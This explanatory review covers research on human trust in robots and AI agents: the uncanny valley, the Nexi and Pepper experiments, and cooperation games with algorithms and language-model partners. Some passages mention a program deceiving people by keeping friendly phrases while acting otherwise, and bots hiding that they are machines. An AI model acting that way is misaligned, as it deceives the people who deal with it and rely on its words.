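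In 42 of the 53 studies, participants also only observed an agent, for example in a photograph or video, instead of interacting with it. Researchers measured trust only by asking participants about it in 46 studies. In the other seven they observed participants' decisions, but never while participants were interacting with an agent in real time. What people say about trust can be misleading. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an agent when it looked more human, but whether they relied on its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

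### Uncertain categories and conflicting cues

If the uncanny valley exists for at least some robots, the unease people feel might be a useful warning. By the law of likelihood, the unease is evidence of hostile goals only if machines with hostile goals cause it more often than other machines do. Whether they could depends on what about a machine causes the unease.

Confusion about whether a face was robot or human accounted for little or none of the relationship between human-likeness and liking in Mathur and colleagues' study. They were testing an old suggestion that people dislike what they cannot classify, and that a face between robot and human is unpleasant because it brings two competing categories to mind. Participants clicked "robot" or "human" as quickly as possible for each of the 182 faces while software tracked the mouse, since people who are torn between two answers tend to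 head for one button and swerve towards the other. About half the participants called a face human when its human-likeness score was around 42. The most disliked faces scored −24, where nearly everybody called them robots, and people did not on average dislike the most ambiguous faces.

In *Understanding the Uncanny*, Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017) showed 72 people pictures of 60 robots and humans and found instead that both ambiguous faces and faces with atypical features provoked aversion. Ambiguity may make some faces more unpleasant, but it does not explain why the valley in Mathur's data is so far from the boundary between robot and human.

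Conflicting cues explain more of the evidence. On this account, mismatches disturb people, such as a mechanical eye in a human face or a human body that moves in jerks. Two faces can look equally human overall and still differ in how well their parts match, and Mathur suggested to Discover that inconsistent features may make some robots especially creepy. The iCog post describes a similar proposal by the neuroscientist Ayse Saygin and her colleagues, that the brain uses a body's appearance to predict how it will move, and that these predictions fail when a human-looking body moves like a machine. Geminoid HI-2, a robot that looks human, became more uncanny when researchers gave it an unsuitable voice or jerky movements. A 2015 review by Kätsyri and colleagues, which Alipour and colleagues cite, also found strong support for the conflicting-cues account, though it rejected the idea that everything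 nearly human is uncanny.

Mismatched features can show people that something is an imitation, which is useful because the argument from analogy is much weaker for a machine than for a person. But they do not show what the machine is for. Clumsy engineering can produce them both in a robot that nurses patients and in one that passes on its owner's secrets. A company with something to hide would even have more reason to pay for a flawless face. Unease would then be more common with machines whose makers have nothing to hide, so feeling it should make people slightly less suspicious.

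A mismatch between a stranger's smile and voice may be more informative, because the person who has to keep up the smile is also the one planning to take the suitcase.

### A model of surprise

*A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa, July 2026) combines uncertain categories and conflicting cues in one mathematical model. It treats affinity as the absence of surprise. In the model, people have one expectation of how human-like robots are and another for humans, and they feel affinity for whatever fits either one well.

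Let *y* be the human-likeness that a viewer observes. For each category, the viewer expects *y* to follow a normal distribution around a mean μ. The variance of this distribution is the sum of two parts. One, σ², is how much the viewer expects members of the category to differ, and the other, *s*², is how imprecisely the viewer sees the thing in question. How well a category fits is the logarithm of the probability density it gives to *y*:

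fit(y) = −½ ln(2π(σ² + s²)) − (y − μ)² ÷ (2(σ² + s²))

The viewer does not know which category is right, so the model weights each fit by the probability of that category, which comes from Bayes' rule:

affinity(y) = P(robot | y) × robot fit(y) + P(human | y) × human fit(y)

Honda and colleagues set the mean for robots at 0 and the mean for humans at 10. They gave robots a category variance of 10 and humans a category variance of 1, since robots differ more from one another. Adding the observation variance of 2 gives a total variance of 12 for robots and 3 for humans. Both categories are equally likely before any observation.

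For a face with a likeness of 6, the robot fit is −2.16 − 36 ÷ 24 = −3.66, and the human fit is −1.47 − 16 ÷ 6 = −4.13. The face fits "robot" slightly better, so the probability that it is a robot is 62%. Affinity is therefore 0.62 × (−3.66) + 0.38 × (−4.13) = −3.84. The same calculation gives much higher affinity at both ends of the likeness scale.

| Observed likeness | Robot fit | Human fit | Probability of "robot" | Affinity |
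|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.16 | −18.13 | almost 100% | −2.16 |
| 6 | −3.66 | −4.13 | 62% | −3.84 |
| 10 | −6.33 | −1.47 | 1% | −1.51 |

The valley is lowest at about 6, where neither "human" nor "robot" fits well. Affinity is higher for a typical human than for a typical robot because the viewer has more precise expectations about humans. Mori's first peak is at 0, the typical robot, and affinity rises towards it among machines that look even less human than people expect a robot to look.

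A second version of the model adds movement, and lowers affinity in proportion to the squared difference between how human a robot looks and how human its movements are. With the same variances as before, affinity is −5.38 if looks and movements are both at 7, and −7.38 if looks are at 9 and movements at 5, although the average is 7 in both cases. Each of these figures describes two observations at once, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

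Honda and colleagues tested the simpler version on 33 adults in Tokyo, using faces blended from robots and computer-generated humans in eight intermediate steps. On each trial, participants saw the original robot and human for seven seconds, then one of the blends, and rated how familiar the blend seemed. The researchers blurred some blends to make participants less certain of what they were seeing. In the model, raising the observation variance from 2 to 8 lifts affinity at a likeness of 6 from −3.84 to −3.08 and slightly lowers it at both ends of the likeness scale. Blurring did make the blends at steps two to six seem more familiar, but it made no significant difference at the other three.

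On other trials, Honda and colleagues blurred the picture of the original robot to make participants less sure what robots look like. Their model predicts that vaguer expectations will make a typical robot less appealing and an intermediate one more appealing. Raising the category variance for robots from 5 to 20 lowers affinity from −1.89 to −2.46 at a likeness of 0, but raises it from −4.27 to −3.54 at a likeness of 6. The second half of this prediction failed, as participants found the blends slightly more familiar after a sharp picture of the robot than after a blurred one. This effect did not vary significantly with how human the blends looked. Honda and colleagues suspect that their model overestimates how much very unexpected things surprise people. Putting a lower limit on the probabilities made the predicted reversal smaller but did not remove it.

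The successful predictions also have a simpler explanation. Blending a robot face with a human one can leave half-transparent features, a problem Mathur and Reichling had avoided by using photographs of real robots. Blurring hides these flaws, which may be why people preferred the blurred faces. The experiment also did not include movement or measure trust, and the researchers recruited only people without a strong resistance to humanoid robots.

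The formula does not account for what a robot does, so two robots that look the same receive the same affinity, even if one returns the money in an investment game and the other keeps it. The viewer's expectations can also change. Honda and colleagues cite *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2015), in which people interacted repeatedly with real robots, as evidence that repeated contact makes robots less uncanny. They suggest that a robot people see often comes closer to their idea of a typical robot. The unease could fade this way even if the machine was working against its owner the whole time.

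### Disease and death

Other researchers trace the unease to defences that evolved for other purposes. Odd skin and stiff movements can be signs of illness, so a mechanism for avoiding infection might respond to a robot by mistake. A related suggestion is that near-human robots remind people of their own death. Both ideas would explain why Mori thought of corpses. They also fit *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents*, which associates uncanniness with disgust, fear and anxiety. However, the same paper mentions that uncanniness may be linked to being unable to explain what one sees, which would fit the model of surprise better.

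Mathur and colleagues note that artificial-looking animals also seem to cause unease, while artificial-looking objects such as cars have a weaker effect. A mechanism for avoiding infection would produce this pattern, because people can catch diseases from animals but not from cars. A mechanism that checks whether faces and bodies look normal would also produce it, whatever its original purpose.

The results for older adults are harder to explain if the unease protects people from disease. Infections are more dangerous for older people, so they should feel the unease at least as strongly, but the older adults in Tu's study showed no dip in liking or trust. This is only one study, and some of its older participants may have seen the photographs less sharply, which alone would make the valley shallower in the Bayesian model.

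Even if the account is right, an infection alarm responds to the condition of a body rather than to goals. A friend with a fever wants the same things as before, and looking ill does not make a robot infectious. A general alarm for danger would come closer to detecting hostile goals, but it would have to respond to a feature that is more common in dangerous machines than in safe ones, and waxy skin is not an obvious candidate. A traveller who relied on such an alarm might avoid a harmless robot at the station and trust a healthy thief with the suitcase.

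### Machines that seem to feel

In 2012 the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that uncanny robots disturb people because the robots seem able to feel. Gray and Wegner distinguish two aspects of mind, experience (the capacity to feel, for example, pain) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). People usually credit machines with some agency and almost no experience, so a machine whose face suggests feelings seems to have something people think it should lack.

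The evidence for this was thin. Oudah and colleagues point out that Gray and Wegner compared just two robots, one uncanny and one mechanical, and showing a valley requires at least a third, more human-like robot. In Oudah's series of images, the more human a robot looked, the more capable of feeling it seemed (a correlation of 0.99). But the most human-like robots, which seemed to feel the most, were also the furthest from the valley. Gray and Wegner might reply that such faces no longer look like machines, so nobody minds if they seem to have feelings. This reply is not fully convincing, because the experimenters had told the players in Oudah's games that all their partners were robots.

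Oudah and colleagues also noticed that the uncanny image seemed much more capable of feeling, but slightly less capable of planning and self-control, than the image before it in the series. They suggest that this combination may contribute to the unease. However, this idea rests on a single image, and the unease could instead affect how much self-control people see in the face. Across the series, the faces that seemed to have more agency were also more pleasant (a correlation of 0.90), and people may simply credit a pleasant face with more self-control.

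Players in the investment game also tended to send more money to robots that they perceived as having more agency. To test whether perceived agency was the cause, Oudah and colleagues gave 150 other people written descriptions of what the robot could do. These players entrusted more money to a robot described as able to plan its actions and exercise self-control, whether or not it was said to feel pain. When they were giving money away, they were more generous to a robot described as able to feel pain. Players who had read these descriptions did not send significantly different amounts to the two faces in the experiment, which were the second and second-to-last in the series. The uncanny face was near the middle, so it was probably not tested. Still, a short description of a robot's abilities seems to have mattered more than a large difference in how human it looked.

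This account is more closely connected to goals than the others, because a machine that plans must have a goal, and one that could suffer might have interests of its own. But the players took the ability to plan as a reason for trust, even though a machine's plans may not serve their interests. If its interests conflict with theirs, being able to plan and control itself makes it more dangerous.

Researchers have since studied unease at a machine's mind separately from unease at its looks, under the name "uncanny valley of mind". Mara and colleagues mention experiments in which participants read about a robot but never see it. Grundke et al. (2024) looked for individual differences in how eerie people find such machines, as others had done for robots' faces. This unease could be a response to something real about a machine, if its abilities are as described. But those abilities would not show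 its goals, since a machine that recognises loneliness could use that ability to comfort its owner or to sell something.

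## Nexi and Pepper

A person's face looks much the same whatever they are planning, but gestures change from minute to minute and might reveal more. Somebody about to cheat a partner may fidget or lean away without noticing. In 2012 the psychologist David DeSteno, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and their colleagues looked for gestures that predict selfish behaviour. They then had a robot called Nexi make the same gestures to see whether people would trust it less.

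### Four gestures

In the first experiment, 86 students talked in pairs of strangers for five minutes, either face to face or by typing messages. They then played the Give-Some Game, which they had not been told about beforehand. Each player starts with four tokens, worth $1 each to that player and $2 each to the partner. If both give away all their tokens, each ends up with $8, and if both keep them, each ends up with $4. If one player keeps everything and the other gives everything away, the first ends up with $12 and the second with nothing. Giving away a token costs the giver $1 whatever the partner does, so the game measures generosity at least as much as trust.

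Players also guessed how many tokens their partner would give. Those who had talked face to face guessed about 37% more accurately than those who had typed, although both groups were equally generous. Typing hides the partner's voice as well as their body, so this comparison does not show that gestures caused the difference in accuracy. The researchers therefore counted 12 kinds of behaviour, from smiling to looking away, in videos of the face-to-face conversations.

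Touching one's hands, touching one's face, crossing one's arms and leaning away together predicted how many tokens a student gave, though no single behaviour did. Students who did these more often gave less, and their partners also gave them less. The link was weak, as a student who made four more of these gestures than the average of about 11 would be expected to give only 0.15 tokens less. The researchers chose the four behaviours partly because they matched these same students' choices, so some of the link may have been due to chance.

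### Nexi's turn

Nexi is a humanoid robot about four feet tall, with arms, hands and a face with movable eyebrows, eyelids and jaw. In the second experiment, 64 people from the Boston area talked to it for ten minutes and then played the Give-Some Game with it. They did not know that two people in another room were operating it. One spoke for Nexi, and the robot copied her head movements. The other controlled its arms and torso. With 31 of the participants, Nexi made each of the four gestures one to three times. With the other 33, it made ordinary conversational gestures instead and moved about as much overall.

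A human actor could not have controlled her gestures as precisely. People make many gestures without being aware of them, so an actor told to cross her arms might also smile less or sound colder, and nobody could tell which change the participants had noticed. Nexi's arms and body made only the movements an animator had designed. The woman who spoke for Nexi did not know which set of gestures it was making, so her voice could not give participants a hint.

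The four gestures increased distrust of Nexi by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants who distrusted it more expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. The coefficients in the researchers' statistical model imply that the added distrust reduced the amount participants gave Nexi by only about a fifth of a token. The gestures did not change how much people liked the robot, so they had not simply made a bad impression.

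People therefore responded to the gestures even when a machine made them. But the gestures were no guide to Nexi's intentions, because the researchers had decided at random who would see them.

### Do the gestures predict anything?

It is doubtful whether the gestures are informative even in people. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students talked in groups of three for ten minutes, then played an unannounced prisoner's dilemma with each of their two partners. An assistant counted the four gestures using DeSteno's instructions. Students who made them more often were no more likely to betray their partners, and their partners were no more likely to guess that they had. Students correctly guessed 109 of their partners' 206 decisions, compared with 108 expected by chance.

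Manson and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different result. In a group of three, a gesture may not be aimed at one person in particular. Their game offered two choices, compared with five in DeSteno's, so it may have missed small differences in generosity. DeSteno's students all came from the same participant pool, and the experimenters did not try to hide the students' choices from each other, so some students may have been protecting their reputations. There is also no strong theoretical reason why these four gestures should matter and the other eight should not. The new study does not settle the question, because its margin of error included a link as weak as the original one.

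In *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust*, Lee, Knox and colleagues (2013), part of DeSteno and Breazeal's team, trained a model to predict from a student's gestures how many tokens that student would give their partner. Its predictions were more accurate than the guesses students made after talking to each other. However, 20 of the 56 pairs came from the original experiment, so this was only partly a new test.

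People also don't read every machine's movements as messages. In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) showed 106 students videos of a hand pointing at one of two boxes before a toy appeared. Each student saw a human hand, a humanoid robot hand or a three-fingered gripper. Eye tracking showed that students looked at the box before the toy appeared if a human or humanoid hand had pointed at it, but not if the gripper had. The gripper had to point with its whole hand, which may have been harder to interpret. Whether students used the pointing was not directly related to how much they said they trusted the hand, so a human-like gesture can direct people's attention without earning their trust.

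### Three conversations with Pepper

The participants who met Nexi judged it before it had done anything that mattered to them. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a robot behaves well at first and then begins to make mistakes. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it had the same things to say but stayed motionless. A hidden operator followed a script in both cases.

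Each man interacted with Pepper three times, and each interaction began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or superpowers. They then did two tasks together. In one, the man imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper then argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's criticism and could then change his ranking.

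The first two interactions went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical reasons. The researchers used four measures:

- **Brain activity.** A sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain.
- **Oxytocin.** Three saliva samples showed levels of this hormone, which usually rises between people who are close.
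- **Reported trust.** The men filled in a questionnaire after each interaction.
- **Influence.** The researchers used video recordings to count how often a man changed his decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

### Less trust and less influence

The firmest finding is that errors reduced both trust and influence, whether or not Pepper used expressive gestures such as nods and eye contact. Influence fell by more than half. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, which draws on another news report, gives scores of 0.25 before the errors and 0.10 after them.

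The men may have changed their minds less often because Pepper's arguments in the third interaction were bad, even if they trusted it as much as before. Someone who judged each argument on its merits would have rejected more of them. The researchers could test whether bad arguments or lost trust was the cause by having Pepper make sensible arguments again after its errors. If the men still ignored it, they would be responding to their opinion of the robot.

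Pepper's earlier influence was not clearly deserved either. In the island task, it argued for an item because the man had not picked it, so it would have defended the opposite choice if he had picked differently. The paintings had no correct ranking. Calibrated trust in such an adviser would have been low from the start.

Another problem is that the errors always came last, when the men had been talking to a robot for a long time and may have been bored or better at resisting its suggestions. Order did matter in a later experiment, described in *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026). People worked with a reliable robot and an error-prone one over four days, and those who started with the error-prone robot felt more rapport with the reliable one when they switched to it. Pepper's errors still probably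 caused much of the loss of trust, since other experimenters have randomly assigned people to competent and incompetent robots and found a similar loss.

### A chain from brain to behaviour

The links between the four measures were more surprising. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people notice when something breaks their expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps them work out what somebody else intends. These two regions at the front of the brain also became more closely coordinated. Men whose two regions were more closely coordinated had more oxytocin, men with more oxytocin trusted Pepper less, and men who trusted it less were less influenced by it. The motionless Pepper's errors did not produce this chain.

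| When Pepper made errors | Expressive | Motionless |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | fell | fell |
| Influence on decisions | fell | fell |
| Oxytocin | rose | rose |
| Coordination between the two brain regions | rose | no such rise |
| More oxytocin went with less trust | yes | no reliable link |
| Less trust went with less influence | yes | no reliable link |

Krueger calls the analyses behind the chain exploratory, meaning they suggest a hypothesis rather than confirm one. With about 25 men in each group, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so the motionless robot's group could have had a moderate link that went undetected. If the correlation between oxytocin and distrust were 0.45 in one group and 0.25 in the other, only the first would be significant, even though a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The chain also consists of correlations,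 so it does not prove that the brain activity raised oxytocin or that oxytocin made anyone suspicious.

Topoglu and colleagues ran further analyses in which the order varied and the measurements were better separated in time. They describe the support from these analyses as "small, directionally consistent", meaning the results pointed the same way but not strongly.

The universities' accounts disagree about whether the expressive robot lost more trust. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust in the expressive Pepper fell faster and further. Drexel University reports that trust in both versions fell sharply, but that only the loss of trust in the expressive one affected what the men did. The researchers' own article for a general audience, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues,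 2026), agrees with Drexel that errors did damage in both cases, and adds that expressiveness changed how the men's brains handled the errors. Krueger's remark that a charming robot "pays a steeper price than a plain one" therefore goes further than the evidence, at least if "price" means the amount of trust or influence lost.

All the participants were young men, and they met only one model of robot. Pepper's hidden operator would have found it hard not to notice whether the robot was moving, and might unintentionally have timed the interruptions differently as a result. Nexi's speaker, by contrast, did not know which gestures the robot was making. Hasan Ayaz, the study's senior author, also has a small stake in the company that makes the brain sensors.

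### A fault or a breach?

Ayaz and colleagues think that expressiveness changes how people interpret a robot's errors. When a motionless robot interrupts, it seems to have malfunctioned, but when a robot that nods and gestures interrupts, it seems to have behaved badly. If they are right, the interruption is evidence about the motionless robot's ability, perhaps only at one task, but it suggests that the expressive robot does not care about you, which is a reason to be wary of everything it does.

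The brain data alone cannot establish this interpretation, because the same regions respond to other things. In another of Topoglu's experiments, people solved mental tasks with a robot, and activity in the front of the brain was higher when the robot was reliable. In physical tasks, activity was higher when the task was harder. The men with the expressive Pepper may have been thinking about its intentions, or working harder to follow a confusing conversation with something that kept moving. Asking them why they thought Pepper had interrupted would have been a more direct test.

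Pepper's errors also make the interpretation hard to test. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) distinguish performance errors, such as misunderstanding a command, from social errors, such as interrupting at the wrong moment. Most of Pepper's errors were social, so they already looked like breaches. A stronger test would have both versions of Pepper drop something. If people resented the expressive robot's clumsiness more, expressiveness would have made an obvious fault seem like a breach.

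People have one good reason to judge the two robots differently. A robot that nods and says "uh-huh" at the right moments seems able to tell when somebody is speaking, so an interruption is harder to excuse as poor hearing and more plausibly a sign of disregard. But this reasoning fails if the robot nods every few seconds whether or not it is listening. Pepper's nods also revealed no difference in goals, since both versions followed the same script.

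The men in this experiment who felt that someone was being rude to them were partly right, because a person in another room was deliberately making Pepper interrupt them. With an autonomous robot, the same feeling would more often be mistaken.

### Errors that people forgive

Expressiveness has helped other robots that made mistakes. Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, had 21 people make a pretend omelette with three versions of the same robot. The first was silent and made no mistakes. The second was silent, dropped an egg and tried again. The third also dropped an egg, but it looked sorry, apologised and explained that it would try another way. Fifteen people said they would give the third robot the job, although working with it took 50% longer. The other six chose the first, and nobody chose the second.

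The talking robot also asked people whether they were ready for each egg, so they may have valued knowing what would happen next more than the apology. Participants also risked little in choosing a kitchen assistant, because the eggs were polystyrene. At the end, the robot asked participants whether it had got the job, and Hamacher and colleagues report that some people may have lied to spare its feelings.

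Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, found something similar with a robot dog. Eighty students took turns with it to search a field for cubes that would help them crack a code. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and either attentive or aloof. The attentive dog followed the student around, hopped about when the student found a useful cube and hung its head when the cube was useless. Poor searching greatly reduced trust in the aloof dog's ability, but students trusted the attentive dog that searched badly about as much as a competent one. The dog's reactions did not make it better at finding cubes, so the students' trust was poorly calibrated.

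Pepper's gestures did not protect it in this way, perhaps because it made a different kind of error. The dog failed at its task but continued to behave like a friendly partner. Pepper nodded along and then talked over people, which contradicted its apparent interest. People may forgive a friendly machine more readily for being incompetent than for being rude. To test this, researchers would have to have the same robot make both kinds of error.

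Friendly behaviour does not always make up for a failed task. In the construction-style tasks of *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot made a successful delivery and looked glad, then fell to 57.0 after it failed. An expressive apology restored some of the lost trust. The more pessimistic participants cared more about whether the robot corrected the mistake than about how sorry it looked.

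An apology can also contain information. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people assemble puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. It then carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the mistake, apologised and corrected it if there was anything to correct. People rated the robot higher when it showed any awareness of its mistake. They also lost less confidence when the robot repeated the same mistake than when it made a different one each time, perhaps because a repeated mistake looks like a single fault they can learn to expect. The experimenters had scripted both the failures and the apologies. Outside the laboratory, a robot that regularly names its own mistakes correctly must have some way of detecting them, which it wouldn't need just to show a sad face. That ability is a reason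 to rely on it more.

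## Repeated games with machine partners

People who met Nexi or Pepper could form an opinion of the robot before they knew how it would treat them. In many experiments on cooperation, people see only their partner's choices on a screen, with no face, body or voice, and can still cooperate with it. They can do this because they remember what the partner did last time and can reward or punish it when they meet again. The agents in the tag simulation had no memory of earlier meetings and had only looks to go by.

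### Why future rounds matter

In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the following payoffs, in points worth 8 pence each.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 30, B 30 | A 0, B 37 |
| **A defects** | A 37, B 0 | A 17, B 17 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does (37 points instead of 30 if B cooperates, 17 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same is true of B. If they play only once and care only about their own points, both will defect and get 17 each, although they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

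Now suppose that after every round there is an 80% chance of another, and that B follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until A defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. If A defects in the first round, A gains 7 points at once but gets 17 instead of 30 in every later round. A can expect four more rounds on average, so defecting gains 7 points and costs 52. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating pays when

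13 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 7

which is true whenever δ is at least 0.35. If the chance were only 20%, A could expect a quarter of a round more and would lose just 3.25 points by defecting, so A should take the 7.

The players in this calculation do not have shared goals, since each would most like to take 37 points and leave the other with nothing. They cooperate only because they expect to meet again. Similarly, a porter who dislikes a commuter may still carry her suitcase carefully every morning to get the next day's tip. Months of good service are therefore weak evidence that he is on her side, because a selfish porter would do the same. She would learn more from how he treats her on the day she moves away, when he has no future tips to gain.

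People cooperate more when they expect to play with the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. No language model playing the same game showed a comparable drop; the largest was from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi cooperated more when partners changed (50%, compared with 28% with the same partner). The prospect of future rounds does not seem to explain why these models cooperated, so an observer cannot assume that, like many people, they would stop cooperating when no future rounds remain.

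Future rounds make cooperation worthwhile only if players expect it from each other. If A and B both expect defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone, and they may go on defecting for the whole game. Each player needs some way to find out what the other intends.

### An algorithm that talks

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tried to build a program that could cooperate with people in many games. They first compared 25 existing algorithms, and S++ did best overall. But when people played four games with it, the pairs reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. The researchers then gave S++ the ability to send and respond to messages, and named the result S# (pronounced "S sharp").

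S# starts by working out a set of strategies from the rules of the game. Some propose a fair arrangement and punish a partner who departs from it, while others try to bully the partner into accepting less. S# estimates the most that each strategy could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its aspiration level, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable. From the rest it picks one that fits the partner's latest proposal, if there is one, and follows it for several rounds. It then updates its aspiration level:

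new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in the last *m* rounds

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the aspiration changes. Suppose S# has an aspiration of 30 points, λᵐ is 0.8, and it has averaged only 17 points because its partner keeps defecting. Its aspiration drops to 27.4, and it will consider strategies it had rejected because their expected payoffs were too low. As long as its payoffs match its aspiration, it has no reason to change strategy.

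In the final experiment, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, through an interface that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor mixed pairs cooperated often. Cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send and not binding, doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as the other pairs did with them, and when they could exchange messages, they did better than any other pairing.

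Crandall and colleagues trace the machines' success to two habits. Once cooperation was established, S# rarely abandoned it, whereas many people did and almost always earned less as a result. S# also usually carried out the plans it proposed, while people broke some of their promises. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of machines if the people had been as loyal and honest as the machines.

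S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. Players still rated its intentions as clear as a human partner's. Its messages were informative because the strategy that chose its actions also generated its words. A robot's painted smile has no such link to its behavior. Someone who wanted a deceptive program could remove the link and keep the same phrases.

### Telling people that their partner is a bot

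The players in that experiment did not know when they were dealing with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether knowing mattered in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, the version without messages. They told about half the players truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the rest the opposite.

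Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people. Cooperation between people declined during the game, while the bots kept it steady by rewarding cooperation, forgiving occasional lapses and punishing prolonged defection. But players cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot, even if it was a person. Disclosing that a bot was a bot reduced cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage over human partners.

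The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third, players cooperated less with a supposed bot even when it had made the same choices as a supposed human. They were thus discounting good behaviour as well as acting on a first impression. The bots adapted in turn. When players knew they were facing a bot, its aspiration level fell further, which made it less likely to seek mutual cooperation. The researchers truthfully told another 190 players that they were facing a bot, and added that people do better if they treat it like a human. These players cooperated no more than those who had not received the advice.

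Honesty about a bot's identity therefore reduced the cooperation it could achieve. The deceived players may have benefited, since those who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (correlation 0.58). Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot cannot ask permission to pose as a human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of concealment. The researchers compare this to orchestras that have musicians audition behind a screen.

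The comparison with a blind audition is imperfect because the jury knows the screen is there and can hear everything it needs to judge the playing. Someone talking to a disguised bot doesn't know that anything is hidden, and may have good reason to ask who controls it and what it will do after the game. A policy of concealment would also protect bots built to cheat. Where the law requires machines to identify themselves, designers need another way to win cooperation.

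### Trusted and exploited

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested this with games that people played only once, so their choices could not affect later rounds. They told players whether they faced a person or an AI, and programmed the AI to cooperate as often as people had in the same position.

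One of their games was a simplified investment game. The first player could end it at once, leaving both with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player, who could give each of them 70 or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. First players passed the decision about as often to an AI (78%) as to a person (74%). After seeing their partner take that risk, 75% of second players shared the points with a person, but only 34% did so with an AI. Of the second players, 83% had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner, so they had not expected the AI to be less generous.

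In the prisoner's dilemma, players similarly trusted their AI partners but took advantage of them. They cooperated with 49% of human partners and 36% of AI partners, although they did not expect significantly more cooperation from one than from the other.

People mainly exploited machines when they could gain by it. Karpus and colleagues tested whether a wish to beat machines might also be a motive, using a game called Stag Hunt. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. Players cooperated with 80% of AI partners and 86% of human ones, a difference that was not significant.

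Another explanation is that people feel less guilt towards a partner they believe has no interests. A machine is not disappointed or angry when it loses points. On this view, there may be nothing wrong with taking its points unless somebody else bears the loss. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, a study of 1,198 participants by von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), people reciprocated substantially more with a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would.

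Guilt also differs between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the simplified investment game, 56% of second players shared with an AI and 66% with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese players also reported more anger and less happiness, so the difference in guilt may partly reflect a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. But that habit would not explain why they felt much the same about exploiting people and machines, while Americans felt bad only about exploiting people.

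The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of both studies, gives another reason in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. She says that if people realise a robot will cooperate "no matter what", they will use it for their own ends. A person who cooperates has usually weighed the temptation not to, and people may feel obliged to show the same restraint in return. They may feel no such obligation to a machine that they think was never tempted.

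### Language-model partners

The programs in these older experiments could choose a move or send a stock phrase, while language models can also discuss the game. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before each one. In the main experiment they knew whether their partners were people or machines. The researchers instructed some language models to help their partners, some to maximise their own points, and some to be fair, which meant balancing both players' interests while slightly favouring the model's own.

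Only the fair models received about as much cooperation as human partners did. The helpful models always cooperated and kept every promise. Players rated them more trustworthy than people but cooperated with them less. This fits Deroy's suggestion, and it also shows that trustworthiness ratings can be poor predictors of how well somebody will treat a partner.

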